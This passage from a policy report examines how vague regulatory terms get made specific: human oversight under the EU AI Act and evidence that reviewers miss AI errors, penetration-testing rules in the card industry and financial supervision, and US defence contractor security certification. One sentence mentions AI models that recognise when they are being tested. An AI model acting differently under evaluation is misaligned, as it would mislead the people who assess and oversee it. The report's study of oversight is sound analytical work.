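The same regulation relaxed the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This leaves Article 26 as the main source of a duty to train overseers.

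### What the model contract clauses add

The Commission's model clauses for public buyers repeat much of Article 14, so a buyer who leaves the optional Annex F blank gets a description of oversight no more precise than the Act's.

The clauses bind the supplier once the contract is signed, so a city that signs in January 2027 can demand a system that can be overridden and interrupted eleven months before the Act would require one. For a tool that was already on the market and hasn't changed, the contractual duty may apply more than three years before the legal one. The city can also enforce the duty itself as a party to the contract, whereas under the Act it would mostly depend on a regulator.

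A city that fills in the annex can be much more exact than Article 14. It could require caseworkers, at their normal workload, to find at least 28 of 40 errors planted among 800 old applications. A team that catches 80% of errors would pass about 96% of the time, and a team that catches 30% would almost never pass. But few town halls have anyone who could design such a test.

### Do overseers catch errors?

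Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green compared the policies' assumptions with existing research, without running an experiment of his own, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff when it fails. He proposed that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and that the public be able to review the evidence.

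The EU's data protection watchdog has reached a similar view of the assumptions (EDPS, 2025). Those it calls flawed include the assumption that automation doesn't influence human judgment and the assumption that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case.

Experiments support part of this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. That last group had only five people, and few hospitals would use a system that was wrong so often. But the drop was large at every level of experience, even though the radiologists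 had the original images in front of them.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants followed the advice of a discriminatory AI as readily as that of a fair one. Both fields are high-risk under the Act, so the Commission's own researchers have found human oversight failing in the kind of work that Article 14 covers.

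Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported less gloomy results in 2023 from three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third group was made up of civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human experts. But people may defer too much to both, so it doesn't show that they catch a machine's mistakes.

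Small design choices also affect how well people oversee AI. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, and paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. Under Article 14, an override button counts as a means to override whether it takes a single click or opens a two-page form. If the study's result carries over to offices, the form would lead to more errors.

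The share of errors that human overseers catch varies with the task, the time available and the kind of mistake, so these findings don't give a single rate. But they make it unsafe to assume that a reviewer with the right training and controls will catch most errors.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose the benefits tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the caseworker who reviews them catches 30% of the errors:

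50 × 0.30 = 15 caught

50 − 15 = 35 remain

Her work reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.5%. This is worth having, but 35 people still receive a wrong decision that a human has approved. An auditor then examines the review procedure and visits another office, where a reviewer with the same tool catches 90% of errors.

| | Reviewer who catches 30% | Reviewer who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Training certificate on file | Yes | Yes |
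| Authority to override | Yes | Yes |
| Manual warns of automation bias | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendations reviewed and signed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Logs kept for six months | Yes | Yes |
| **Wrong decisions that remain** | **35** | **5** |

The auditor checks every row but the last and gives both offices the same clean report. Counting overrides wouldn't help much either. If the first caseworker also overrules ten correct recommendations, her log contains 25 overrides, which looks like vigilance, but there are still 45 wrong decisions, only five fewer than if she had not reviewed the recommendations.

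Somebody has to check decisions to find the missing errors. Rechecking 200 of the 1,000 at random would turn up about seven of the 35. This would show that something was wrong, but not how much the caseworker contributes. A trial with planted errors measures her contribution directly. If she finds 12 of 40 planted errors, her catch rate is probably between 18% and 45%. That estimate is rough, but easily precise enough to distinguish her from the reviewer in the other office. Spreading the 40 errors over 800 cases keeps them as rare as in real work, which matters because people search less carefully for things they seldom find.

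The same arithmetic shows why separate checks matter in biometric identification. If 50 matches are false and two people each independently catch 30% of them, both miss a given error 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so about 25 false matches get through. If the second person sees the first one's approval and agrees without checking, 35 get through, although the log would still show two signatures.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that better systems are harder to supervise, because people trust them more and so notice fewer of their failures. This is plausible, but decisions can still improve overall. Suppose an upgrade cuts the tool's errors from 50 to 10 and the caseworker, now more trusting, catches only 10% of them. Nine wrong decisions remain instead of 35. But the caseworker now catches only one error, so an office that still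 cites human review as its main safeguard is mistaken about what protects its claimants.

### Paperwork or impossible detail

Critics of European standard-setting expect the oversight standard to require paperwork rather than testing because companies do most of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. These firms know how the systems work, but they will also have to pay for any test the standard requires, and a document usually costs less than a trial with real users.

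Other groups have less influence. In slides for a January 2026 seminar that CEN-CENELEC (2026) hosted, the European Trade Union Confederation called its right to give an opinion on draft standards "nice to have" but said it carried limited power. National standards bodies cast the votes, and the confederation said it didn't have the 34 experts it would need to place one with each. Unions represent the people who would have to do the overseeing, so their absence could affect clauses on workload.

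The committee's work is also hard to follow from outside. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the public can't see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman called these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still suggested ways to make the process more open.

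The draft partly supports the critics. Most of its headings concern functions and records, but it also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which a committee interested only in paperwork would be unlikely to include. EN 18286, the first published JTC 21 standard written specifically for the Act's regulatory purposes, covers quality management systems, which are largely about procedures. This may be weak evidence of the committee's motives, because the Act requires such a system and committees have written similar standards for decades.

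The opposing view is that nobody could specify oversight in advance for every use. A radiologist has minutes to study an image, a machine operator may have half a second, and a teacher checking an exam-marking tool can come back to it the next day. A 90% catch rate might be too low for the radiologist and meaningless for the machine operator. EU product law has left technical detail to standards since 1985 for similar reasons, as the Commission told the European Ombudsman. But even a standard has to cover hospitals, banks and schools with the same clauses.

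This is a good argument against a universal number but a weaker one against measurement, because the Commission's request already treats accuracy in a way that avoids the problem. A provider could likewise be required to choose a suitable measure of oversight, test it with typical users and declare the result. A hospital could then compare two products by how many of their errors radiologists caught, and could ask any provider that had declared no result to explain why.

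Cost is the more serious objection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical studies. An 800-case trial at six minutes a case takes 80 hours of one reviewer's time, and a provider would need several reviewers. A provider could afford that for a tool that will judge a million applications, but a small firm selling a tool to three clinics could not. The result would also depend on the conditions of the trial, and reviewers who know they are being tested may try harder than they do in routine work. A sensible standard might therefore require trials only where errors are serious and the number of decisions is large, and leave routine checks of live decisions to the deployer. Article 26 already requires deployers to monitor their systems, but they must follow the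 provider's instructions, so they are less likely to recheck finished decisions if those instructions don't mention it.

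## Penetration testing in finance: a loose security term made specific

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system so that its owner can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. It is the closest precedent for AI red teaming. The payment card industry made these tests compulsory in 2004 but barely described them, and took more than ten years to make a fuller description binding. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU later designed a much more demanding test, which they supervise themselves.

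### One sentence in 2004

Companies that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private standard that card companies impose on banks by contract and banks pass on to shops. The first version, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), required penetration testing of "network infrastructure and applications" at least once a year and after any significant upgrade. It did not specify who should do the testing, what method they should use or whether anyone had to fix the problems they found. The White House's 2023 definition of AI red teaming left much the same questions open.

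The drafters had specified a tester in the requirement just before this one, which covered vulnerability scans, a routine check in which software searches for known weaknesses. Only vendors that the card industry had qualified could run the external scans. The drafters were therefore stricter about who could run these scans than about who could perform penetration tests, which are harder.

Without a description of a penetration test, a company could buy a scan and call it one. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008) explained that a penetration test differs from a scan because the tester tries to exploit weaknesses as well as list them. The Council, which five card companies had founded in 2006, also advised that testers be organisationally separate from the people who run the system, and that companies fix what testers find and test again until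 the result is clean. None of this advice was binding. The Council also had no reporting requirements for penetration tests, so it had no regular way to see how companies did them.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures, Version 2.0* (2010) included some of the advice in its instructions for assessors, who check whether companies comply. Assessors had to verify that the company had repaired exploitable weaknesses and repeated the test, and that the tester was qualified and, "if applicable", organisationally independent. The requirement itself still did not mention repairs, repeat testing, or the tester's qualifications and independence.

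A company could meet the requirement with modest testing. *PCI DIY* (2011), a guide from the security company Rapid7, told readers that they didn't need an outside consultant if they could show the assessor that their own tester had suitable training or experience. A retailer could have sent a network engineer on a course, given her two days to attack the online shop and the office network, fixed the faults she found and passed.

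### The 2013 revision and version 4

Version 3.0 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2013) replaced the short requirement for penetration testing with a list of what a test must include. Version 4.0 refined the list in 2022.

| | 2004 (1.0) | 2010 (2.0) | 2013 (3.0) | 2022 (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Open | Open | Based on "industry-accepted" approaches | The company must also document it |
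| Scope | Networks and applications | The same, from inside and outside | The whole perimeter around card data, critical systems and the barriers that isolate them | Clarifies "inside" and "outside" |
| Tester | Open | Assessor checks qualifications and, "if applicable", independence | The same | No change listed |
| After a finding | Open | Assessor checks repair and retest | Company must repair and retest | Repair depends on the company's own view of the risk |
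| Records | Open | Open | The method must specify how long to keep results | At least 12 months |

Since the 2013 revision, companies that rely on barriers to limit their compliance work have had to test those barriers by attacking them at least once a year. Suppose a hotel chain has 500 computers, 20 of which handle card numbers. If a firewall isolates those 20, the chain can leave most of the others out of its compliance work, which saves a lot of money. But if a technician once opened a hole in the firewall so that the booking desk could print receipts, an intruder might reach the card data from any of the other 480. The yearly test is meant to find such holes.

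The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS and PA-DSS Version 3.0 Change Highlights* (2013) gave the reasons for the revision. Users of the standard had asked for more detail on penetration tests and stricter checks of scope, assessors were inconsistent, and some companies had suffered breaches after complying and then letting their security lapse.

The new text still contained a vague term, "industry-accepted". *PCI DSS 3.0* (2013), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, called the duty to use an industry-accepted method a significant change, but an industry can accept poor methods. The Council reduced this risk by citing a 2008 NIST testing guide as an example, so a company that did far less would have to explain why. The Council did not tighten the rule on who could do the testing, so the retailer's engineer could still do it.

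The new penetration-testing rules were only recommendations until 30 June 2015. The revision lag was more than seven years if counted from the 2008 guidance, or under two if counted from August 2013, when the Council reported the requests for more detail. The longer figure seems fairer, because the advice on retesting was already published in 2008 and the Council could have made it a requirement in 2010. The loose wording appears to have been locked in for several years before the revision fixed it.

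The Council's revision schedule guaranteed the repair but also delayed it. In 2010 the Council had moved from a two-year to a three-year cycle, after companies asked for more time to adapt. Once published, though, a new version applies to everyone. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Council Publishes PCI DSS and PA-DSS Version 3.0* (2013), the old version expired at the end of 2014, and nobody had to renegotiate thousands of contracts to replace it.

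The PCI Security Standards Council gave more explanation in its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), which is also non-binding. SecurityMetrics, a company that sells such tests, wrote in *New penetration testing requirements explained* that the new guidance was 40 pages long and that the 2008 version had left too much room for interpretation. Dark Reading's *PCI Council Publishes Guidance On Penetration Testing* reported that the 2015 guidance covered how to write a test report and included three case studies.

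Version 4 tightened some requirements but loosened the one on correcting weaknesses. Under version 3, companies had to correct any exploitable weakness that testers found. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) describes correction under version 4 as "in accordance with the entity's assessment of the risk". This is sensible for a trivial fault, but it gives discretion to the company that pays for the repair. Since 31 March 2025, version 4 has also required service providers that host many customers on shared systems to support those customers' external penetration tests, which can't be done safely without the host's cooperation.

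### Tests that regulators supervise

The Bank of England and two other British regulators took a different approach with CBEST. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the scheme's tenth anniversary. In a CBEST assessment, specialists first work out who would plausibly attack a particular bank. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, and regulators use the findings to judge the bank's weaknesses and its plans to fix them.

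In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a similar framework that national authorities could choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial institutions to undergo this kind of test, normally every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which took effect that July, sets out the details and mirrors TIBER-EU. Regulators therefore had about seven years of practice with the method before its details became law.

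The regulation calls the exercise threat-led penetration testing and distinguishes it from a conventional penetration test, which often examines one system in isolation. A threat-led test covers an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. For a bank, the steps are:

1. The authority notifies the bank that it must run a test. The bank has three months to submit a plan and six to define the scope, which its board and the authority must both approve. A small control team manages the test and keeps it secret from other staff.
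2. An outside intelligence provider studies likely attackers, which typically takes about four weeks. The head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios, and all but one must reflect actual threats. The authority approves the provider's report.
3. The testers write a plan. Once the control team and the authority have approved it, the testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks and report progress every week.
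4. The control team tells the bank's defenders that there was a test. The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack and the defenders within ten, and the two sides replay what happened.
5. After the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.
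6. The authority issues an attestation, which confirms that the test met the requirements and not that the bank kept the attackers out.

Some of this wording is as loose as anything in AI policy. For example, the authority approves a scope if it will lead to an "appropriate and effective" test. Unlike in AI policy, an official must apply those words to a particular plan before the test starts. At least two test managers work on each test, and they need enough skill to challenge the testers' proposals. The Commission also encourages authorities not to have these managers supervise the bank during the test, so that the bank can treat the test as a chance to learn.

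Secrecy is essential because defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual. AI evaluators have a similar problem with models that recognise a test, but they can't solve it by limiting who is told about the test.

The card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is stricter than the EU regulation on one point, because it requires a repeat test to verify repairs, whereas the regulation's articles require only a plan. The authority can study that plan, but without a repeat test it has weaker evidence that the repairs worked.

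### Testers, costs and coverage

An external test team under the EU rules needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together, its members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and the testing company must carry insurance and supply five references. Under DORA, the significant banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly may use only external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must hire external testers for every third test. The intelligence provider must always be external.

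These criteria exclude the engineer with a training certificate, but they also make it hard for new testing companies to get started. The Commission evidently expected shortages, because it lets a bank that can't find a qualified provider hire a less qualified one if the bank manages the extra risk. In Britain, the Bank of England urges firms to change providers between CBEST assessments, partly to avoid depending too much on one company, and will question firms that don't. Both measures suggest that the supply of qualified testers is limited, though neither shows how many there are.

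The work is expensive. Three testers for 12 weeks and two intelligence specialists for four weeks add up to 44 person-weeks. At a hypothetical rate of €1,500 a day, that would cost €330,000 if everyone worked full time, excluding staff at the bank and the authority. One engineer would cost €7,500 for a week at the same rate.

This is one reason why the EU limits the duty to institutions whose failure could do wide damage. They include systemically important banks, central clearing houses and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt an institution that meets these criteria if its risk doesn't justify a test, and can require tests from other firms based on their importance and risk. This combination of numbers and judgment should stay suitable for longer than a threshold alone, like the one for frontier models in California.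 Most financial companies aren't covered. Britain introduced a related framework, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring similar testing to more firms.

### What the results can show

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. They exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords staff had saved in spreadsheets, and help desks that didn't check who was calling. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* noted that the banks had access to public data on known weaknesses and still struggled with patching.

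The same institutions rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. They may be right, since a bank can understand its attackers well and still have weak passwords. But a regulator who saw only the self-assessments would have had a much more reassuring picture.

The Bank didn't publish the number of tactics that failed, so the figure of 469 is not a failure rate. It also gave no results for individual firms, and it first published observations on tactics in this form in 2025, so there is no trend to follow. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had already stressed basic security "again". The repetition could mean that tests don't change behaviour, that each year's tests reach different firms, or that good attackers will always find something neglected in a large bank. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same firms over time,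 or tested firms with similar untested ones.

Data on the card industry are no more conclusive. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, reported that the share in full compliance at an interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019. The figure covers the whole standard, including passwords and physical access, so it is weak evidence about penetration testing, and stricter assessors could have caused part of the fall. IAPP's *The impact of new payment card industry standards on business* noted that compliant companies had suffered breaches too, which shows only that compliance doesn't guarantee protection. Researchers would need breach rates for comparable companies before and after the 2013 revision to learn whether it prevented breaches.

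There is therefore good evidence that the texts improved and that supervised tests find serious weaknesses, but little evidence on whether the improved texts or the tests have made theft or disruption less common.

### What AI buyers have and lack

Bank regulators can order a test, watch it and read the findings, so they learn which parts of their method work. An American agency that buys AI can get some of these powers by contract. GSA's clause, for instance, lets the government run its own assessments. But each agency sees mainly its own suppliers, and when the federal government briefly demanded red-teaming results, they did not all go to one office. The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor, because developers that sign the code of practice must report to it on their most capable models. A city buying a hiring tool has no such authority to support it.

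The card industry repaired its wording with less supervision. It had one body responsible for the text, a fixed revision date and an old version that expired for everyone. The overhauled US purchasing rules have a four-year review cycle comparable to the Council's, but a new federal clause doesn't automatically replace the old one in signed contracts. A buyer could copy the card industry by requiring suppliers to follow the current edition of a testing standard, with a year to adapt to each new one. Suppliers would want a say in the revisions, as companies have at the Council.

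Penetration testers also have clearer targets than AI red teams. Before the attack, they agree on "flags", such as gaining access to a particular payment system, so everyone can tell afterwards whether they reached them. AI red teams can set flags for some harms, such as making a benefits assistant reveal another claimant's file, but there is no equally clear flag for a subtly discriminatory answer.

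AI buyers may have a cost advantage because many government agencies use the same few AI models and could share a test. DORA allows institutions that depend on the same technology supplier to run a pooled test. If 50 agencies shared the €330,000 test, each would pay €6,600, less than the price of the engineer's week. Each agency would still have to test its own data, instructions and staff, since those differ.

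The length of the tests is a harder problem. A bank that used its full six months for scoping, tested for the minimum 12 weeks and took all the time allowed for its reports would need about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals. In that time, an AI supplier might replace its model several times. A threat-led test for AI would have to be much shorter, or focus on parts of the system that outlast any one model, such as access controls, monitoring and the people who respond when something goes wrong.

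## "Adequate security" in US defence contracts: from self-attestation to certification

The US Defense Department's security clause comes with a detailed list of requirements, unlike the card industry's 2004 rule on penetration tests. But for years, the department's main evidence that a contractor had met the requirements was the contractor's own word. In July 2026, the department suspended the outside checks meant to change that.

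### A loose definition with a list attached

Defence suppliers hold a lot of unclassified information that would help an enemy, such as engineering drawings and test data. The government calls it controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Defense Department's supplement to the main federal purchasing rules (DFARS) has a standard clause, 252.204-7012, that requires contractors to give CUI "adequate security". The current clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), defines the phrase as protection "commensurate with the consequences and probability of loss, misuse, or unauthorized access". An older edition, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding covered defense information and cyber incident reporting* (2015), has the same definition.

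The clause adds a minimum to that definition. Without one, a 12-person machine shop could argue that a locked office and an antivirus program were "commensurate" with the value of its drawings. Contractors that keep CUI on their own systems had to implement the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 by 31 December 2017. They must report security incidents within 72 hours and pass the clause on, unaltered, to any subcontractor that will handle the information. They must also take further measures when they "reasonably" decide that these may be necessary, so in Kaplow's terms the clause supplements a set of rules with an open standard.

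Some of the 110 requirements are also loosely defined. One requires contractors to limit unsuccessful log-in attempts but doesn't give a number, so a company that allowed 50 guesses could say it had set a limit.

### Complying by planning to comply

A contractor that signed the clause promised to follow the list, but the department had no regular process for checking. In September 2017, with the deadline approaching, the department advised companies that they could document their implementation with a system security plan and "plans of action" for the requirements they hadn't yet met. It set no general time limit for finishing those plans, so at a minimum a company had to write down that it would fix a weakness later.

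The department took a firmer line in June 2022. It warned in a memo that a contractor with no plan, or no progress on its plan, might be in material breach of contract, according to *What is DFARS 7012*, a guide from PreVeil, which sells compliance software. A company making slow progress still had a fairly good defence against a claim of breach.

Since November 2020, contractors have also had to give the department a score. It starts at 110, and each missing requirement costs five, three or one points, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Suppose the machine shop has these gaps:

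| Missing requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | 5 |
| Scanning its systems for known weaknesses | 5 |
| Encrypting CUI on laptops and phones | 3 |
| Rules for password complexity | 1 |
| A limit on failed log-ins | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** |

Its score is 110 − 15 = 95, which is high on a scale that runs down to −203 for a company that meets none of the requirements. A thief who guessed one employee's password could still log in and copy the drawings.

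The 2020 rule required contractors to have a current score on file before they won a contract, but it didn't set a minimum. A company scoring 95 and one scoring −50 were both eligible, provided each had reported its score honestly.

### What the auditors and prosecutors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) was the first prominent public evidence that the arrangement was failing. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, involved no CUI, or involved only CUI kept on government systems. They found security deficiencies at all nine remaining contractors, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication, unrepaired vulnerabilities and poor protection of CUI on removable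 media.

Nine companies are a small sample, and the auditors didn't choose them by a statistical method. If they had chosen at random, and half of all contractors had no such problems, the chance of finding problems at all nine would have been about one in 500. But a company could fall short on one of the 110 requirements and still be reasonably secure.

The audit's findings about the department are stronger because they don't depend on the sample in the same way. Contracting offices had no process for verifying security before or after awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contracts involved CUI. The department therefore couldn't tell how much of its information the contractors held.

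The auditors also wanted exact figures where the list had none: passwords of at least 15 characters, and accounts that lock after 15 minutes of inactivity or three failed log-ins. The department's chief information office refused, arguing that government-wide rules on CUI prohibited stricter requirements. The auditors disagreed. The federal oversight website still lists the DoD Office of Inspector General's recommendation on passwords as open.

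The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) examined ten research contractors. All ten violated the NIST requirements, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. The audit noted that the 2020 rule on scores didn't apply to existing contracts, including the ones it reviewed. Weak security at those companies could have continued unnoticed even after the department tightened its rules.

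PreVeil reports that the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in fiscal 2025 from nine cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. Raytheon, its parent RTX and two related companies paid $8.4 million over allegations that an internal system used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts lacked required controls and a security plan.

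Two smaller cases show how inaccurate a score can be. MORSE Corp reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it the correct score was −142, but it didn't correct its entry for almost a year. It paid $4.6 million, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. LOGZONE, a small Alabama contractor, paid $507,144 in June 2026 after government assessors deducted 280 of a possible 313 points, giving it a score of −170.

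These penalties give companies a reason to report honestly, and a company can be liable even if it was never hacked. But prosecutors usually hear about a false score only if an employee reports it or the government happens to assess the company. Nine settlements a year, some outside defence, is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of companies that handle CUI.

### Two attempts at certification

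Congress ordered a consistent security framework for defence contractors in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020. The Department of Defense responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to check whether contractors follow the rules they have already accepted. The 2020 version had five levels, required an outside assessment at every level and did not accept plans to fix shortcomings later. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, objected to the cost and complexity.

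The department announced a simpler design in November 2021 and made it official in October 2024. It has three levels:

| | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| Level 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
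| Level 3 | The most critical CUI | 110 plus 24 | The government, every three years |

The redesign allows repair plans again, within limits. At Level 2, a contractor needs at least 88 points for a conditional status and must close the remaining gaps within 180 days. Those gaps must all be one-point requirements, with a narrow exception for encryption. The machine shop has 95 points but would fail because it lacks multifactor authentication and two other heavily weighted items. A competitor that missed five one-point requirements would score 105 and could have 180 days to fix them. On paper, the deadline prevents contractors from keeping repair plans open indefinitely, but a contractor that assesses itself also decides whether it has closed the gaps.

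A further rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), took effect on 10 November 2025 and put the programme into contracts, with four phases over three years. Phase I relied on self-assessments. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessments for many contracts involving CUI. Government-led assessments at Level 3 would have followed in 2027, and in 2028 the programme would have reached all covered contracts, including extensions of older ones.

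The revision lag depends on which change is treated as the repair. The duty to report a score took effect 16 months after the July 2019 audit, but it only made self-attestation more systematic. The rule that made a CMMC status a condition of award came six years and almost four months after the audit. Outside assessment, which would have addressed the auditors' main complaint, still isn't a general requirement after more than seven years. On the original schedule, the programme wouldn't have fully covered older contracts until more than nine years after the audit.

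The definition of "adequate security" didn't change in all that time and perhaps didn't need to. But the department also kept relying on contractors' own statements that they complied. The auditors had recommended the better practice of checking contractors before award and at least once a year afterwards, and the department had the power to require it. Cost and the need to build an assessment industry explain much of the delay, which makes this a fairly strong case of lock-in up to 2025.

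### The suspension of Phase II

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II and all later phases. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The accompanying memo called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to recruit more suppliers quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026).

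Under the suspension, contracting officers also had to remove requirements for outside or Level 3 assessments from existing contracts before the next extension or at the next scheduled administrative change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). By contrast, the 2020 rule on scores had not applied to existing contracts.

Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and report their own scores, and the government may assess selected companies itself. Ramish and Prince warn that the pause may increase contractors' legal risk. An outside assessor could have caught an honest mistake before the company certified it to the government.

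A shortage of assessors would have made the November date difficult anyway. CSIS reports that the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors by late 2025. The department had estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. If each assessment takes three assessors two weeks, and assessors work 50 weeks a year, 633 of them can complete about 5,300 assessments annually. At that rate, assessing every company once would take more than 14 years, but a certificate lasts only three. Assessing every company every three years would take about 3,100 assessors. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) likewise say the programme needs thousands.

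GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of verification. On assessor quality, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) recommended that the accreditation body, the Cyber AB, verify the employment status of the certified staff at organisations it had already approved.

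The cost argument is weaker than it looks. The department put the cost of a first outside assessment for a small company at about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessors. The Small Business Administration estimated that total costs could reach $594,000, but CSIS explains that this figure includes the new systems and staff a company may need to meet the requirements. Contractors handling CUI have had to meet those requirements since 2017, so suspending the assessment saves the cost of the systems and staff only for companies that weren't complying. Still, $102,000 is a lot for a 12-person company that hasn't yet won a contract, and some main contractors had demanded Level 2 from suppliers that didn't handle CUI.

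The department asked industry for advice, including on "optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. The Cyber AB, whose business depends on third-party verification, answered that there was "absolutely no substitute" for it. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which relays reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and some also cited the cost of outside assessments.

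In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. According to Hive Systems, the changes include clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had approved none of them by the end of October. The suspension was still in place on 10 November, the original date for Phase II.

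### The edition frozen in May 2024

The clause requires contractors to follow the edition of NIST SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", which should keep new contracts up to date without an amendment. But on 2 May 2024, the department issued a class deviation that held contractors to revision 2 instead. Twelve days later, NIST published revision 3.

The department had good reason to issue the deviation. Without it, a company that answered one solicitation from 13 May and another from 15 May would have had to follow two different sets of requirements, possibly on the same computers. Revision 3 has 97 requirements instead of 110, because NIST merged some, dropped others and added new ones. The scoring system, assessor training and the draft certification rule all relied on the old 110. Companies that had spent years preparing for an assessment would have seen the requirements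 change just before it began.

The Department of War's programme page still names revision 2, more than two and a half years after NIST replaced it. Revision 2 dates from 2020, but NIST carried its security requirements over from the previous edition, so contractors are working from a list about ten years old. The 2024 programme rule also specifies revision 2, so to move to revision 3 the department would have to amend that rule as well as withdraw the deviation.

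One improvement in revision 3 is directly relevant to the 2019 audit. The old text required contractors to limit failed log-ins, while the new one also has blanks where an agency can specify the number of attempts and the period. The department published its values for revision 3 in April 2025, but it doesn't apply this more exact text. This is lock-in as defined for the other cases, although it began as a deliberate and sensible choice.

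The department's officials seem to recognise the problem. Hive Systems reports that the chief information office gave the Cyber AB "outdated standards" as one reason for the July suspension. The task force's options include a move to revision 3. Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report* notes that GAO had also listed changing security standards among the risks to the programme. Fixed expiry dates like the card industry's would have kept the old list from staying in force indefinitely.

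### AI security joins the same system

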